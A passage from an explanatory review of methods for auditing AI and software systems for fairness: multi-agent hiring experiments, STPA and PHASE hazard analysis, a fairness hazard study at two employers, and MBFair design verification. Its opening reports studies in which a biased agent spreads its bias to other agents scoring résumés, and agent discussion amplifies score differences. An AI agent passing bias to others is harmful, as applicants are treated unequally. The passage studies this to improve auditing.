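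The records also stated each person's sex, and the agents had to answer yes or no. In a résumé, sex may be apparent only from a name or a women's sports team, and an agent can express bias in a lukewarm summary without rejecting anyone. The inserted stereotypes were so blunt that some models moved in the opposite direction, and the same models might accept a subtler version. The artificial balance of men, women and outcomes makes comparisons easier, but the error rates don't predict those in a real applicant pool. No human recruiters took part, and they might catch a biased recommendation or defer to it.

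*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real hiring. The researchers used 8,000 synthetic résumés, made by writing 200 originals in 40 versions that suggested different genders and ethnicities, and gave four evaluators different criteria. A single agent with biased instructions influenced the others' scores, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. In Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected teams, by contrast, the effect of one replaced answer usually faded in the next round. Ganesh and colleagues also had agents review 1,950 real conference papers without inserting any bias, and the differences in scores between research areas grew as the discussion continued. Using several models in one team didn't prevent these problems.

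A company could replay past cases with biased answers inserted into its own team of agents, using both blunt and subtle versions, and with random answers as a control. It would need to be able to rerun the agents, because a log records what each agent answered but not what it would have answered if another agent had replied differently.

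## Hazard analysis of ethical harms before deployment

In hazard analysis, analysts start from a description of a system and ask how it could cause harm, so they can consider harms that nobody has measured. Engineers use it to work out how an aircraft or a nuclear plant could hurt people before anyone builds it, and researchers have begun to apply it to unfair treatment. It doesn't require a working team of agents, as replaying past cases through one does, or records or simulations of real decisions, as the earlier audits did.

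### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for complex systems that combine software, machinery and people. Older methods are mainly used to find parts that could break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

Suppose a city's benefits office uses software to score claims for fraud risk. If a claim scores highly, a caseworker can suspend payment. The office then writes to the claimant, who has 30 days to appeal to a panel.

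The analysts first name the losses, which are the ways the system could deprive people of things they value. Here, eligible people could go without money, the office could treat ethnic groups unequally, claimants could lose the chance to contest a decision, and the city could pay fraudulent claims. The analysts then describe the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. For the loss of the chance to contest a decision, the hazard is that a suspension is in force and the claimant doesn't know the reason or can no longer appeal.

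In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each of them gets back. The caseworker controls payments and sees the fraud score and the claimant's replies. A manager sets targets for the caseworkers and receives monthly totals. The panel can reverse a suspension. The analysts also note what each person believes about the process they control, because those beliefs may be wrong. A caseworker might think that a high score means a colleague has already checked the claim.

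The third step is to ask how each action could create a hazard. STPA provides four prompts, which the table applies to the office's duty to tell claimants why it has stopped their money.

| Prompt | Unsafe version of the action |
|---|---|
| Nobody does it | The office suspends the payment but sends no letter |
| Doing it causes a hazard | The letter gives a false reason, so the claimant appeals on the wrong point |
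| It happens too early or too late | The letter arrives on day 31, after the appeal deadline |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The helpline answers questions for one week, although claimants have 30 days |

In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. The letter might be late because the 30 days run from the decision, while the printing contractor sends letters once a fortnight and nobody reports returned mail. The reason might be false because the software shows only a score and the caseworker has to guess what raised it. Each explanation suggests a requirement. The 30 days should start on delivery, and the software should show the caseworker which facts raised the score.

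No group measure would reveal this harm if the office sent everyone the same useless letter, because suspension rates, error rates and successful appeals could all be equal across groups. The small number of appeals might even look like a sign that claimants were satisfied.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, use STPA to turn ethical principles into checkable requirements. They treat a wrong explanation as a separate hazard from a missing one, and trace it to causes such as an unsuitable explanation method or inappropriate data. One resulting requirement is to test explanations on data that resemble the system's actual inputs. Some of their other entries are less useful. For example, they list missing data documentation as a loss and the failure to obtain it as the matching hazard, which is nearly the same thing, and they don't identify what a person would lose as a result.

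### PHASE and the choice of losses

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. One warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, one sets insulin doses for diabetes patients in Canada, and the third is a set of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers used their findings to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

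PHASE keeps the four steps but adapts them to AI. Analysts count social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creativity, alongside injuries. They draw the system boundary around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and design but have little control over what the model learns. The same software can also play different roles. The sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Analysts also consider how retraining or new uses could change a system after its safeguards are in place.

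In the sepsis case, the researchers identified the hazard that a doctor could misdiagnose a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect alert. They argue that a test of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss this hazard. That is plausible, but nobody audited the same system by another method. A trial in which doctors used the alert might well expose the same problem.

The results also depend heavily on who names the losses. For the sepsis alert, the list contains injury or death, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of privacy. For the insulin system, it contains injury or death, reduced quality of life, inefficiency and financial cost. Neither list includes the possibility that the system works less well for one group of patients, so the later steps give analysts no reason to look for it. The lead researcher based the sepsis analysis mainly on a published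 paper and a meeting with the system's developers, and the babies' parents were not involved.

Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values affect the result, but argue that a written list makes omissions visible, so that other people can challenge them. This works only if the people at risk see the list or somebody represents them. The researchers recommend drawing on existing catalogues of harms and on research with affected communities.

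### Fairness hazards at two employers

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most detailed test of hazard analysis for fairness in real organisations. The method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, which is older and simpler than STPA. Analysts draw the process, look for possible unfairness at each step, rate its impact and likelihood, and propose a remedy. They don't need to work out a full structure of control and feedback.

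The researchers studied recruitment at an international manufacturer headquartered in Belgium and at a school of a Swiss university. They interviewed staff for two hours about how hiring worked, then drew the process as an activity diagram in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for software designs. This type of diagram shows actions, decisions and the flow between them, with a separate lane for each role. The staff corrected a written description of the process by email. Two researchers then separately marked hazards on printed copies of the diagram and compared their results.

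| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 2,000 | About 150 |
| Staff who took part | 1 director | 2 human resources specialists |
| Activities and decision points in the diagram | 35 and 10 | 58 and 12 |
| Hazards on the final list | 15 | 14 |
| Found independently by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Found by only one analyst | 8 | 8 |
| Share of process elements affected | About 27% | About 17% |
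| Length of feedback session | 30 minutes | 2 hours |

Most of the hazards came from people and procedures. At both organisations, a manager could tailor a job description to a preferred candidate, and reviewers could judge people differently as they grew tired. The university could appoint student assistants without advertising the job, and senior members could dominate its selection committees.

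AI created some less obvious hazards. If the university uses a language model to write interview questions, a candidate who has practised with the same model may have an advantage. Comparing groups would be unlikely to expose this, because the candidates who benefit might come from all of them. The harm from a tailored job description is also hard to detect in outcome data, because the people it discourages never apply. But a hazard analysis could not have shown that women in Barcelona did worse in competition for full-time jobs. Finding that required counting who reached the shortlists.

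The analysts rated each hazard's impact on a five-level scale and its likelihood on a four-level scale. For example, a likely hazard with high impact counts as a high risk. Broccia and colleagues did not give detailed guidance for choosing the levels or test whether the ratings were reliable. The ratings made little practical difference in this study, because the analysts proposed remedies for all 29 hazards.

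### How far the analysts agreed

The two analysts independently agreed on fewer than half of the hazards. At the manufacturer, one found 9 of the final 15 and the other found 13. At the university, they found 9 and 11 of the final 14. After discussion, they kept every hazard that only one of them had found.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. If they had found hazards independently and every hazard had been equally easy to find, the manufacturer would have had about 17 hazards (9 × 13 / 7), two more than on the final list. The same calculation for the university gives 16.5 (9 × 11 / 6), or two or three more than on its list. The true numbers are probably higher, because a subtle hazard is likely to escape both analysts. University staff pointed out one hazard that the diagram had left out, which concerned informal or exceptional personnel situations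 outside the normal hiring process.

Analysts can also report a hazard that doesn't exist. At the university, the analysts listed a lack of clear responsibility for overseeing recruitment, but one of the specialists replied that she oversaw the whole process for professorships and that nobody could complete an appointment without the required approvals.

The manufacturer's director confirmed most of the hazards, while the university's staff corrected more of them. The university may have had more safeguards, but its feedback session was also four times as long. The director had an average of two minutes to consider each hazard and its remedy, so her agreement is weaker evidence.

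The study doesn't show whether two separate teams would reach the same results. Both analysts worked from the same diagram, and one had led the development of the method. Two teams that each interviewed staff and drew their own diagram would probably differ more.

The staff found most of the remedies useful or feasible. The university's specialists particularly liked the proposal to collect each committee member's assessment before the discussion, to give quieter members more influence. The director agreed that the layout of a CV could affect how reviewers judged it, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal for her company. Neither organisation tested the remedies as part of the study, and the researchers did not consult any job candidates. The results therefore support the method as a way to prompt useful discussion among staff, but provide no evidence that it makes hiring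 fairer.

### Cost and company culture

The method took little of the employers' time. The interview and feedback session took the director two and a half hours and each of the university's specialists four hours, plus some emails. The analysts probably spent longer, but Broccia and colleagues don't report their hours. PHASE can require more contact with the people involved. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met monthly with specialists for eight months, and for the image generators she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

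Companies may be reluctant to pay for this analysis. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people whose jobs at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of AI. They introduced the participants to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part or step can fail and multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and detection. Each introduction took about five minutes, so the participants' answers are first impressions.

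The practitioners welcomed the structure of both methods, and liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose. They were less sure where a diagram of the system should stop, or how to analyse a general-purpose model that has no fixed use. One objected that nobody may know whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely. This is a problem for FMEA and for the ratings in fairness hazard analysis, but less so for STPA, which doesn't require an estimate of likelihood.

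Their main concern was company culture. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and the people who assess risks often lack the power to change the products. One product manager said companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Others worried about who takes part in an assessment, since finding outside experts and explaining the project to them takes time that teams rarely have.

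Neither safety method can settle whether a system should exist. An example from the research is software that classifies people by gender. STPA might make it slightly safer without addressing the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all. In the benefits office, an analysis could improve the letters while everyone still assumed that software should score claimants for fraud.

### Checking a software design for hidden paths

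A computer can do part of the search for hazards if the design is precise enough. Ramadan, Konersmann and colleagues developed *MBFair*, a method for checking UML designs before programmers write the software. It converts a design into statements in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must hold as a process runs, and checks whether they are true. The researchers applied it to a bank's services, a delivery system and a loan system.

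The standard it checks is a strict form of individual fairness. *Fairify* (2022), which verifies neural networks against the same standard, defines a model M as fair if there are no two possible people x and x′ who meet all three of these conditions:

1. x and x′ are the same in every attribute that isn't protected.
2. They differ in at least one protected attribute.
3. M(x) ≠ M(x′), so they receive different decisions.

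This definition doesn't require an agreed scale of similarity, unlike the definition of individual fairness based on distances between people. But it matters where the analyst applies it. In an example adapted from *Model-based Discrimination Analysis* (Ramadan, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018), a bank forbids its loan software to discriminate by citizenship. The software never receives the customer's citizenship, but it does receive a field that records whether the customer gets free currency exchange, which another part of the bank offers only to foreign merchants.

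Suppose the software approves anyone who has a high income or free currency exchange. A foreign merchant with a low income gets the loan because they have free exchange. If the same person were a local citizen, they would not get free exchange, so the software would refuse them. A test of the loan software alone would miss this, because it would compare two people with the same entry in the currency exchange field. An analyst has to follow that field back through the design to find that it depends on citizenship.

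Such a check needs no records of past decisions, and when it succeeds, it covers every applicant the design allows, including kinds of people who have never applied. However, it applies only to the design, and programmers may build something different. According to *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025), *MBFair* handles only software with explicit if-then rules, not machine learning. It also checks only individual fairness, so it can't detect unequal selection rates or error rates.

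A design with no path from a protected attribute to the decision can still discriminate through a proxy. The bank's loan process doesn't use gender, but one input records whether the customer receives job announcements, which the bank sends only to local citizens trained in accounting. If more women than men have that training, the input carries information about gender. This link exists in society, not in the design, so finding it requires data about the customers. Ramadan and colleagues therefore suggested combining the design check with a statistical analysis and treating the results as warnings to investigate further.

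Using the same personal information can be lawful for one purpose but questionable for another. In the 2025 paper, one AI component uses nationality to assess the risk of money laundering, as banking rules permit, and passes its score to another component that sets credit limits. A design check can reveal this connection, but lawyers and managers have to decide whether to allow it. The check also compares only the decisions, so a benefits office that sent everyone the same useless letter would pass.

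Checking designs by hand is unreliable. *MBFair* reports a user study in which people analysing UML models without the tool had a 46% chance of overlooking real discrimination. The analysts in the recruitment study also marked UML diagrams by hand, and the one who found fewer hazards missed 40% of the final list at the manufacturer and 36% at the university. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but both results are reasons not to rely on one person reading a diagram.

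### Fairness requirements in practice

A computer can only check a requirement that is precise. Ramadan and colleagues criticise the example requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background", because it defines neither fair treatment nor financial background. They argue that a requirement should specify whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not use to distinguish between those people, which data the system may use even if the result is unequal, and which fairness measure applies.

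For the benefits office, such a requirement might be that, among eligible claimants, citizens and foreign residents have equal suspension rates, except for differences that declared income explains. An auditor could test this. The right to contest a decision needs a different kind of requirement, for example that every claimant receives the actual reason for a suspension at least 30 days before the appeal deadline. The researchers plan to help engineers write fairness requirements with a knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts from law and fairness research, but the tool in the paper is still a proposal. They also note that EU law prohibits discrimination, but its data protection rules restrict the collection of some of the personal data that would help detect it.

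Practical guidance tends to concentrate on later stages of development. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents, selected from 400 search results. Of the 686 relevant passages in these documents, 78 defined fairness requirements, 202 described how to manage them, 231 discussed why systems violate them and 175 discussed the consequences. The definitions mostly concerned non-discrimination and equal treatment. The advice on managing requirements varied, but it focused mainly on model training and bias reduction, monitoring and evaluation, and data handling.

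The counts partly reflect the search terms, which covered causes and consequences separately. Published guidance may also differ from what developers do. But if developers follow only these definitions, they could easily overlook the right to contest a decision, because a system can deny it to everyone equally.
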